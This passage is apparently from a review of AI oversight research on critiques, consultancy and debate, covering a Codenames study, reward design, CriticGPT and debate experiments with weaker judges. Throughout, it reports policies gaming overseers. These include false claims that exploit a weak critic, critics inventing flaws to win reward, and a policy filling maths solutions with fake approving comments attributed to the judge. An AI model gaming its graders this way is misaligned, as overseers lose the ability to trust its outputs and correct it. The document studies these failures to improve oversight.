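A reader of the study also objected that a critique in this game can never be too persuasive. The most damaging critique always uses the bad word closest to the clue, and that word also determines the true score. An overseer that compares similarities correctly will therefore never reject a true claim because of a clever but spurious critique. One of the researchers replied that the biased overseer covers this case, since a critique is too persuasive if the overseer overestimates how close a bad word is. But the biased overseer in these runs only underestimates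 that closeness, so the runs did not test spurious critiques that succeed. The reader proposed mixing neutral words in with the bad ones. A critic could then pass off a neutral word as a bad one to an overseer that can check only a few of the words.

### Turning a verdict into a reward

The overseer gives a number from 0 to 6 under direct grading, which can serve as the reward, but only a yes or a no under consultancy and critiques. Experiments with language-model judges have the same problem and usually solve it by turning the verdict into a finer-grained score. Kenton and colleagues used the share of eight votes that were favourable, and Wang used the judge's odds of answering "Yes". But claims in the Codenames study also differ in size, so the researchers had to decide how much more reward a claim of five words should get than a claim of two.

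The obvious rule pays one point per target if the overseer accepts the claim and nothing if it rejects it. Suppose the policy has listed $t$ targets, and the chance that all of them are right is $q$. Let $p$ be the chance that one more word would be right as well, given that the others are. Adding it changes the expected reward from $qt$ to $qp(t+1)$, so it pays only if

$$p > \frac{t}{t+1}.$$

A second word has to be more than 50% likely to be right, and a sixth more than 83%, because one wrong target forfeits the points for all the others and a longer list has more points to lose.

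Under this rule the policies learned to claim a single word. This may be partly because they all began as Llama 2 models that the researchers had fine-tuned on random outputs in the right format. A randomly chosen target beats all four bad words one time in five, so a one-word claim scores 0.20 on average. Two random targets both beat all four bad words only one time in 15, so a two-word claim averages 0.13. The reward therefore favours short claims from the first step, and a policy that has stopped making long claims gets no further training on them.

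The researchers replaced this rule with a reward that grows exponentially. In a simplified version, an accepted claim of $t$ words earns $b^t$ and a rejected one earns nothing. An extra word then pays when $qp\,b^{t+1} > q\,b^t$, or

$$p > \frac{1}{b}.$$

This threshold doesn't depend on how many words the policy has already listed. The researchers recalculated it for each batch of training games by dividing the batch's average number of targets by the maximum of six. If the policy averages three targets, the threshold is 0.5 and each extra word doubles the reward. If it averages 4.5, the threshold rises to 0.75 and each extra word increases the reward by a third. This discourages the policy from drifting towards very long or very short claims when its clues have not changed. The actual reward also accounted for the KL penalty, used a separate formula for rejected claims, and was scaled so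 that a well-calibrated policy would earn roughly its true score.

The same difficulty comes up when developers train models to write factually accurate answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if the retrieved evidence contradicts nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 20 statements earns the reward 36% of the time, and an answer with five earns it 77% of the time. The reward by itself therefore favours answers with fewer statements. A KL penalty counteracts this by keeping the policy's answers close to its original ones.

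Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding only the share of true statements led to shorter and less detailed answers. Paying for detail opened another loophole. When they asked one model who Leon Wildes was, it correctly called him an immigration attorney and then supplied a large number of true facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three terms:

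$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\ln(1+F) + \mu W.$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported statements, $T$ is the total number of statements, and $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of detail and overall quality. On six benchmarks, the trained model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower on average, and its answers were 23% more detailed.

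In this formula, each additional fact adds less than the one before, whereas in the Codenames reward each additional word adds more. They differ because of how much a mistake lowers the reward. Adding one false statement to 50 true ones lowers the first term by only about 0.02, so a small bonus for detail is enough. In Codenames, one wrong target loses the whole claim, so the bonus has to grow with the amount at stake.

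### Results of the training runs

Yoav and colleagues trained a separate policy for each combination of overseer and arrangement that could make a difference. All the policies started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is far weaker than current models. The critic was a second model, trained alongside the policy. The researchers then tested each policy on 4,096 random games. These results are from the runs without the adversarial incentive, an extra reward for fooling the overseer.

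| Arrangement | Overseer | True score | Overseer score | Reference score | Overseer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% |
| Direct grading | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.40 | 3.06 | 49% |
| Direct grading | Negligent | 2.78 | 4.22 | 2.78 | 43% |
| Direct grading | Biased | 2.69 | 4.26 | 2.69 | 41% |
| Consultancy | Flawless or lazy | 3.11 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 100% |
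| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.10 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.14 | 0.88 | 71% |
| Critiques | Flawless, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 91% |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 1.90 | 0.22 | 72% |

Some overseers share a row because their runs were identical. The researchers started the duplicates with the same random seeds and stopped them after seeing that the first few training steps matched exactly. The reference score is what a flawless overseer would have given. For consultancy and critiques, it comes from an overseer that checks the policy's claim in full and ignores any critiques.

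Under direct grading, the negligent overseer's score gap was 1.44 and the biased overseer's was 1.57. Some of this gap existed before training. An overseer that sees only two of the bad words would overrate a random clue by 0.8 on average, scoring it 2.0 instead of 1.2. Training widened the gap because the policy learned to write clues that the overseer overrated. The lazy overseer underrated its policy by 0.66, but that policy's true score was only 0.23 below that of the policy trained with a flawless overseer. In this game, missing good words does much less harm to training than missing bad ones.

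With the negligent overseer, critiques raised the true score from 2.78 to 2.95, about a third of the way to the 3.29 that direct grading achieved with a flawless overseer. With the biased overseer, the true score was slightly lower with critiques (2.60) than without them (2.69). With the flawless overseer, critiques lowered the true score from 3.29 to 2.95.

These differences are modest and each comes from a single training run, so some may be due to chance. The arrangements also differ in ways besides what the overseer sees. A yes or no carries less information than a score from 0 to 6, and the reward formula is different. The runs had also not fully converged, and the critique and consultancy runs lasted 672 steps while the direct-grading runs lasted 336. The true score reached 2.7 within about 50 steps under direct grading with a flawless overseer, 200 under consultancy and 300 under critiques.

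A simpler experiment removes most of these complications. The researchers replaced the trained policy with a program that drew eight random clues, worked out the best targets and critiques for each, and kept a clue with the highest reward. With the negligent overseer, direct grading produced a true score of 2.16 and an overseer score of 4.16. Critiques brought both to 3.07, closing the gap. With the biased overseer, the true and overseer scores were 2.24 and 4.20 under direct grading, and 2.25 and 4.21 with critiques. This experiment shows more clearly that critiques correct negligence but not bias, because its critic never misses. The trained critic missed quite often, and the difference between the two experiments gives some idea of how much those misses affected the results.

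### Why the overseer score started high and ended low

In the critique run with the flawless overseer, the overseer score started above the true score, then quickly fell below it and stayed there. At the start, the critic produced random critiques, and most of them missed the flaws.

In the "harbour" clue, the false four-word claim allows 16 possible critiques (four bad words against four targets), and only "beach" against "sailor" is valid. If the critic uses its three attempts on different critiques chosen at random, it finds the valid one with probability 3/16, so the claim passes 81% of the time. The overseer score in these runs is four for an accepted claim and zero for a rejected one, so it averages 3.25, compared with a true score of 3. Once the critic has learned to name "beach" against "sailor" every time, the average drops to zero, while the true score remains 3.

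Much of the later shortfall therefore comes from a difference in what the two scores count. The true score counts the good words that the guesser picks, whatever the policy claimed. The overseer score gives no credit for a clue that covers three words if the policy claimed four or none. In the consultancy run with an overseer that judged every claim correctly, the overseer score still averaged only 1.46, compared with a true score of 3.11. In the best-of-eight experiment, where the program always claimed the right words, the two averages were equal.

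The rest of the shortfall comes from information the overseer does not have. If the policy makes no claims, the overseer learns nothing about how good the clue is, and a developer who saw only the verdicts could not tell a 3 from a 0.

The reference score is on the same scale as the overseer score, so the two can be compared fairly. With critiques and a flawless overseer, the overseer score averaged 0.78 and the reference score 0.24. The overseer was therefore too generous by 0.54, although it looks too harsh by 2.17 when compared with the true score. It was too generous because it accepted false claims whose flaws the critic had missed. Adding critiques still reduced the negligent overseer's excess generosity, which was 1.27 under consultancy. But critiques introduced errors for the flawless overseer, which had made none under consultancy, because it could now check only what the critic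 pointed to.

### Claiming nothing or everything

The policy in the critique run learned to claim either no words or all six. An average overseer score of 0.78 therefore means that the overseer accepted a six-word claim in about 13% of games, and a reference score of 0.24 means that such a claim was true in about 4%. The difference of 9 percentage points equals the overseer's error rate. About seven in ten of the six-word claims the overseer accepted were false, even though its accuracy was 91%. Claims of no words can't be wrong, and these easy cases raise the accuracy.

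Yoav and colleagues suggest that the policy preferred six words because a longer claim makes the critic less likely to find a valid critique by chance. This holds if only one target is weak. When a single bad word beats a single target, one critique in 16 is valid against a four-word claim and one in 24 against a six-word claim. For the "harbour" clue, a longer claim makes a chance find more likely, because each extra word adds more valid critiques. Even so, a long claim can earn a higher reward when the critic is poor. The table assumes that the critic picks three different critiques at random and that each extra word doubles the reward.

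| Words claimed | Valid critiques | Chance that the claim passes | Average words credited | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 12 | 100% | 3.00 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1 of 16 | 81% | 3.25 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 3 of 20 | 60% | 2.98 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 5 of 24 | 48% | 2.87 | 30.6 |

The six-word claim is false and fails more than half the time, but on average it earns almost four times as much as the true three-word claim. If the policy earned one point per word, all four claims would earn nearly the same amount. With a critic that always finds a valid critique, only the three-word claim would earn anything under either rule. The exponential reward stopped policies from being overcautious, but it also made training depend much more on a good critic.

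The policy's other habit was to list no targets when it could not find a clue that the overseer might accept for six words. It did this because an empty list received a higher reward than a rejected claim.

The clues changed too. Under consultancy, the policy wrote clues whose logic a person could follow, possibly because it had to name the words each clue was for. Under direct grading, the clues suited the guesser but looked alien to the researchers. The critique policy's clues also looked alien. A policy that always lists every word or none doesn't need to work out which words its clue fits.

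### How much work the overseer does

Critiques also reduce the number of comparisons the overseer makes. The flawless overseer made an average of 8.96 comparisons per clue under direct grading, 4.52 under consultancy and 2.25 with critiques. Direct grading takes about nine because finding the closest of four bad words takes three comparisons, and checking six good words against it takes six more. With critiques, the overseer needs at most three, one for each critique, and it can stop as soon as a critique succeeds.

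The direct-grading run had half as many steps, so it used about as many comparisons in total as the consultancy run. The critique run used about half that number. For a given number of comparisons, the critique policy improved fastest at first, but direct grading soon overtook it. Late in training, critiques and consultancy gave similar true scores for the same number of comparisons. Each critique step trained two models, so it took about twice the compute of a consultancy step. The extra compute could still be worthwhile if the overseer is a person whose time is expensive.

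The saving should be larger on longer tasks. With 60 good words and 40 bad ones, the flawless overseer would need 99 comparisons to score a clue directly, and still only three to check three critiques. But the number of possible critiques of a claim that lists every good word would rise from 24 to 2,400, and the critic would have to find a valid one among them.

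## Checking and training the critic

In Codenames, a critique is a single comparison that the overseer can always check. Critiques in ordinary language can fail in more ways. A good one identifies a real flaw that matters to the verdict and that the overseer can check.

Suppose a critic reads the hundred-clause housing bill for the legislative aide. If it points out that clause 40 lets large landlords register as small ones, the critique passes all three tests, and she can confirm it by reading the clause. If it reports a misspelt word in clause 12, the flaw is real but should not change her score. If it warns that a tax credit in clause 70 will raise rents within ten years, it may well be right, but she would need an economist to check. Without one, she can only trust the critic or ignore it. Saunders and colleagues suspect that some tasks have no critiques that are easier to check than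 this. Judging a climate plan, for instance, raises economic questions that depend on climate predictions.

### Missed flaws and invented flaws

A critic that reports every possible flaw misses few real ones but invents many. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers are right, and that such a critic finds a real flaw in 80% of the wrong answers and invents one in 30% of the right answers. An overseer that believes every critique accepts 80 wrong answers and rejects 180 right ones. An overseer that checks the critiques, and recognizes two-thirds of the invented flaws as false, accepts the same 80 wrong answers but rejects only 60 right ones. A more cautious critic might find a real flaw in half of the wrong answers and invent one in 5% of the right answers. An overseer that believed all of its critiques would reject only 30 right answers but accept 200 wrong ones. The better an overseer is at checking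 critiques, the more possible flaws the critic can report without causing too many right answers to be rejected.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied this tradeoff with CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4 to review ChatGPT's code. The model is long out of date, but their test method is still a good template.

Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also tried to insert bugs that an existing critic would miss at least once in three attempts. Every altered program therefore had at least one known flaw. The contractors then rated several critiques of each program on whether they caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or included invented bugs or nitpicks, and on how helpful they were overall. A reward model learned to predict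 the overall ratings, and the critic trained on that model's scores.

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another directory whose name starts the same way would also pass the check. A programmer can confirm this in a few seconds.

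Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on programs with ChatGPT's own mistakes. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they did not know some of the software libraries. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT without critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

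CriticGPT also invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more inventions and nitpicks as well as more real bugs. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $h$ is the number of passages that the critique comments on. Suppose one critique comments on two passages and scores 1.0, and another comments on five and scores 0.4. The longer critique wins if $\lambda$ is above 0.2. Raising $\lambda$ therefore buys fewer missed bugs at the price of more invented ones.

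Human contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reviewers with CriticGPT's help outperformed reviewers without it 60% of the time.

Inserting bugs into code shows which bugs a critic misses, but does little to show whether it reports bugs that don't exist. Testing for that requires outputs with no errors, which are harder to find. Contractors agreed with each other less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained on such code did worse. But a critic trained mostly on altered programs may learn to report bugs in correct code, because nearly all its training examples contain one.

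Saunders and colleagues had used planted flaws in a similar way in 2022. They asked some people to write summaries with a serious flaw that was hard to spot, and others to criticise the summaries. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see a model's critiques. The summary writers judged 73% of the unaided critiques and 71% of the aided ones to be valid, so the aided reviewers found more planted flaws without raising noticeably more false alarms.

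### Recognising a bad answer without being able to explain it

A critic can fail to point out a flaw because it does not notice it, or because it notices but cannot explain it. Saunders and colleagues tried to separate these cases by measuring three abilities on the same scale. Generation ($G$) is the average quality of a single answer from the model. For discrimination ($D$), the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed. For critique ($C$), the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less severe flaw is kept.

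Suppose a single answer is right 60% of the time. A perfect selector choosing between two answers would raise accuracy to 84%, because both are wrong only 16% of the time. If selecting by the model's own ratings raises accuracy to 76% and selecting by its critiques raises it to 70%, then $D - G$ is 16 points, $C - G$ is 10 points, and $D - C$ is 6 points. $D - C$ roughly measures what the model can detect but does not put into words.

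Models did better at discrimination than at critique on summaries and a logic puzzle, but the reverse was true on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the difference changed little as models got larger. Some of it may come from cues other than hidden knowledge of flaws. For example, a model might recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to be poor, which helps it pick the better summary but gives it no flaw to report. Critique also has an unfair advantage, because a person checks the critiques and discards the bad ones.

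A model that cannot explain the faults it detects could lead training to favour worse outputs. Suppose a policy can write either a sound bill that deserves an 8 or a bill with a loophole that deserves a 4. The critic can explain the sound bill's minor faults but not the loophole. An aide who takes off points only for faults she can confirm might give the sound bill an 8 and the other a 9. Training on her scores would then reward the policy for writing the bill with the loophole. Saunders and colleagues conclude that developers should train critique until it is at least as good as generation, and ideally as good as discrimination.

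They label this argument "highly speculative". It assumes that people can judge the task correctly once they have good critiques. On a task that people cannot judge, nobody would know how good the model's generation or discrimination was, so nobody could confirm that its critiquing was as good. Their measurements for summaries also rely on human raters, who miss flaws themselves. A critic may also sometimes find flaws that a discriminator misses. If no programmer knows about some common security hole, a discriminator trained on programmers' labels will not learn to detect it, but a critic might still describe it in a way that a programmer can confirm.

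Saunders and colleagues also tried replacing the model's direct ratings with its critiques when it had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. The model either rated each summary directly or wrote several critiques and used its own estimate of how helpful the best one was. Writing more critiques improved the second method, but it seemed to level off below direct rating. The researchers suspect that the model's estimate of helpfulness favoured nitpicks over serious flaws.

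### When a critique improves a judge's verdict

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The critic could agree with the answer, so it did not have to invent a flaw. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In June, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on competition mathematics. The table shows the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers.

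| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Direct grading | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
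| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the May results, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no real difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair on code fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted was 7 to 10 points lower with debate, while false rejections barely changed. Rebuttals added nothing in those pairings, where the judge gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of answers.

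Elasky and colleagues propose that for a critique to help, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critique instead of taking it on trust. All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone is not enough. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers and, as mentioned earlier, the judge relied on the critic instead of checking. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. In the successful pairings, the rate was at least 78% in every format.

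Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so model capability alone could explain the result. Elasky and colleagues treat the conditions as a hypothesis because they had so few pairings.

In the June results, debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings, but a developer who uses direct grading should compare debate with direct grading instead. Debate beat direct grading by 5 to 19 points in four pairings, and was at most a point better, or worse, in the others. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate looks useful only because consultancy did so badly. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that a proposer's defence of its own answer often persuaded the judge.

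They also came to doubt how much the judges really checked. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They suspect that judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without really checking it, even though the instructions told them to check. This seems to conflict with the high checking rates reported in May, although a judge could write out its own derivation and still adopt the critic's conclusion. The two recall figures are also hard to compare because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which the judge would find harder too.

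If a judge copies the critic, the critic is in effect the overseer, and nobody is checking it. That did little harm here because no critic had been trained to win. One reader objected that the setup was closer to a grader with extra help than to an adversarial debate. A developer could test the judge more directly by showing it made-up critiques of correct answers and counting how many of those answers it rejects.

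### What to reward a critic for

The table shows what a critic would earn for each of four critiques under three simple rewards, assuming that the answer to the problem is a total and that the overseer believes every critique. The critic gets 1 if the overseer rejects the answer under the first reward, if the overseer's verdict is correct under the second, and if the policy's revised answer is right when the original was wrong under the third.

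| Answer and critique | Rejection | Correct verdict | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, real flaw that the policy can fix | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, invented flaw, but the policy redoes the sum and gets it right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, real flaw that the policy cannot fix | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer, invented flaw, and the policy keeps its answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A critic rewarded for convincing the overseer, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, can learn to write spurious critiques while training alongside the policy. Developers can detect this by including answers they know are right and measuring how often the overseer rejects them after a critique. Human ratings, which CriticGPT trained on, carry a similar risk because they can reward a critic for sounding thorough. The planted bugs were therefore an important check on whether CriticGPT was finding real bugs.

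Rewarding the critic for a correct verdict removes its incentive to attack right answers. Elasky and colleagues plan to train with a similar reward. When the proposer and the critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gets anything. This method needs an answer key during training. It also rewards the critic for taking the correct side even if its reason is bad, so with a judge that doesn't check critiques, it could get full reward by writing "there is an error in line 3" under every wrong answer. Comparing its critiques with planted flaws would expose this, as would using a judge that rejects an answer only after confirming the stated flaw.

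Other researchers reward the critic for the improvement that its critique causes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, do this for agents that shop on a simulated website or run simulated science experiments. The agent makes an attempt, the critic comments on it, and the agent tries again. If the score goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic earns

$$\ln\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_1 + \eta},$$

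with $\eta = 0.1$. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, because the last few improvements are usually the hardest to find. A critic cannot earn more by splitting one improvement into several steps, since the rewards for the steps add up to the reward for the whole.

Even with this formula, training can still reinforce a critique that lowers an attempt's score. Training compares eight critiques of the same attempt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. All eight share the same $s_0$, so it cancels out. If an attempt scores 0.9 and all eight revisions score lower, training still reinforces the critique that lowered the score least. If the comparison also included a revision made without a critique, the critic would have an incentive to give no critique when it has nothing useful to report.

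In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared second attempts with and without a critique. Late in training on the shopping task, a second attempt raised the agent's reward by 0.23 points without a critique and by 7.54 with one. But the critic had seen the official scoring criteria and the score of the first attempt, so some of this gain may come from the critic passing on information the agent lacked. They warn that if the scoring is biased, the critic may learn to exploit that bias instead of diagnosing real faults, and that the policy may inherit the problem.

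A revision can also improve for reasons unrelated to the critique, as in the second row of the table. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this for creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. Its judge, gpt-oss-120b, reads the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision together. It checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the policy followed the critique, whether that weakness improved, and whether the revision still fits the task. It then gives a single score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

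They compared critics by how much their critiques improved the same first drafts on a writing benchmark. The first drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| What the policy saw before revising | Average gain |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A critique from gpt-oss-120b, without critic training | +1.49 |
| A critique from a critic rewarded for good critiques | +1.90 |
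| A critique from a critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| A critique from a critic rewarded for the whole sequence | +2.78 |

About a third of the best critic's gain would have happened without any critique. The rest depended on the critique's content, since a critique of a different draft did worse than no critique. The trained critics outperformed the 120-billion-parameter model despite having only 8 billion parameters. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues found that a judge preferred the critiques written by larger critics, but these critiques improved the revisions hardly any more than those from smaller critics. Even an excellent critique can require a change that the policy is unable to make.

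This reward is itself an overseer score, so a critic can exploit it by recommending whatever the judge favors. If the judge favors long answers, the critique "add more detail" will appear to identify a real weakness that the policy then fixed. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and it chose the same best critique out of four as the original judge in 89.5% of cases. That rules out quirks of one model but not biases the two share. A small blind test with people is better evidence. On 50 writing tasks, they preferred the policy trained with the new critic to one trained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques by 35 to 7, with 7 ties and one task without a majority.

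A developer can also leave the critic untrained and filter its critiques. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had weak models criticise the answers of stronger ones. They kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a check for relevance and usefulness. They then trained the strong model to answer without the critique as it would have answered with it. Its accuracy at following detailed instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Its accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

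The correctness check tests only the revised answer, so a pointless critique of an already correct answer will pass if the policy leaves the answer unchanged. Only the relevance check can remove such a critique. The correctness check also needs an answer key, although the method is meant for tasks that may lack reliable labels.

Jin and colleagues also report gains before any training, but they did not test revision without a critique. On the instruction-following task, they gave the strong model 16 chances at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. The model solved 78% without revision. It solved 88% when it revised, even with critiques chosen, where possible, from those that had led it to change a right answer to a wrong one. This suggests that much of the benefit on that task came from having a second try. On a set of hard science questions, the model did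 no better with the same kind of bad critique than without revision (83% and 84%), so the quality of the critiques mattered there.

All rewards for improvement give the critic no credit for pointing out a serious flaw that the policy cannot fix. This weakness matters more for oversight than for writing help. If the housing bill rests on a power that the legislature does not have, no redrafting will help, so a critic trained this way would get a higher reward for commenting on clause 12, even though the aide most needs to hear about the missing power. A developer who wants critiques for scoring should therefore test the critic on planted flaws that the policy cannot repair.

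### When the policy outgrows its critic

A critic that was useful early in training can become less useful as the policy's mistakes change. Li and colleagues sorted the critiques in their shopping task by how specific they were. Early in training, 62% gave only general guidance and 13% identified a precise error. By the late stage, general guidance had dropped to 9% and precise errors had risen to 42%, because the agent had stopped making crude mistakes.

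They then trained a 4-billion-parameter agent again, this time with a frozen critic. Its final score on the science task was 68.6, compared with 82.9 when the critic kept learning and 79.1 with no critic. The critic seems to have been frozen from the start, so it may have done badly because it was never trained for the task, not because it had become outdated. The shopping task offers better evidence that a frozen critic becomes outdated, since the run with the frozen critic looked strong at first and fell behind later.

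Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which both critics received training. One trained on 6,000 writing tasks before the policy changed, while the other trained on 2,000 tasks in each of three rounds, with the policy updated after each round. The policy's final score was 75.96 with the critic trained all at once and 76.72 with the critic trained in rounds. Some of this small difference may come from the policy's own training data being more recent. They also trained critics for three different policies and used each to help the same 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained for that model raised its score by 3.63 points, while critics trained for smaller models raised it by 2.29 and 2.75. An outdated critic is much like one trained for a weaker model, so it would probably still help, but less.

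Retraining the critic is one response, but developers first need to know whether it has fallen behind the policy. To check, they can regularly plant flaws in the policy's latest outputs and compare how many the critic catches with how many it catches in older outputs. If it still catches the flaws in older outputs but misses more in the latest ones, it has fallen behind.

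## Training the policy and the critic together

When a policy and a critic train against each other, either can learn to exploit the judge that rewards them both. The judge scores the policy too high if the policy exploits it, and too low if the critic does. Both have happened in experiments, and the low scores harmed the policy less than the judge's error rate suggests.

### One model in two roles

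In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one Gemini model played both the policy and the critic, with different instructions for each role. In either role it reasoned privately first, and the judge and the other player saw only the text it wrote afterwards. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess.

Each training example trained either the policy or the critic. To train the policy, the model wrote several solutions to a problem and one critique of each. To train the critic, it wrote one solution and several critiques of it. About half of each batch trained the policy. Kenton and colleagues ran this four times and compared it with three runs of direct grading and one run in which the reward was based on the answer key.

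Under direct grading, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The judge's Matthews coefficient (MCC) declined steadily, so its verdicts had less and less to do with whether the answers were right. With a critic, the MCC held up much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak, which was about 2 points higher than under direct grading. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than direct grading's, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

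Debate's gains may have lasted longer partly because the policy trained more slowly. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers quartered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and used only half of each batch to train the policy. After the same number of steps, the debate policy had probably moved less from its starting point and had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence from their starting points would show how much this matters. Slower training less obviously explains debate's higher peak, but that difference is small.

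### What the policy learned with and without a critic

Under direct grading, the policy learned to write comments that approved its own work, as if they came from the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

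In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The policy noticed that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives $2^7$ possible sets, and answered 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders, so the right answer is

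$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

The policy filled its solution with invented remarks, attributed to the judge and the critic, about how clean the logic was. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

In the debate runs, the policy did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solutions step by step. In one case, the policy minimized an expression using a boundary value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge confirmed the error and rejected the answer. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why debate keeps the judge accurate, or why accuracy levels off below the level reached with the answer key.

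The researchers also found that tricks for fooling the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the answer key determined the reward, the policy earned much more on its training problems than on new ones. With a judge, this difference was much smaller, and it grew only a little when they cut the training set to a fifth of its size. Even a small number of exploitable problems could therefore teach a policy to exploit the judge everywhere.

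### Word limits and the critic's own tricks

The critic's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and to report only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. A second set of instructions, to give the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour. The critic was rewarded only for rejections, so training overrode the instruction to confirm correct solutions.

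The trained critic raised some genuine objections, pointing out skipped steps and unjustified claims. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. When the policy correctly solved a problem about logarithms in a geometric sequence, the critic objected that the solution contradicted itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge checked that case and accepted the solution.

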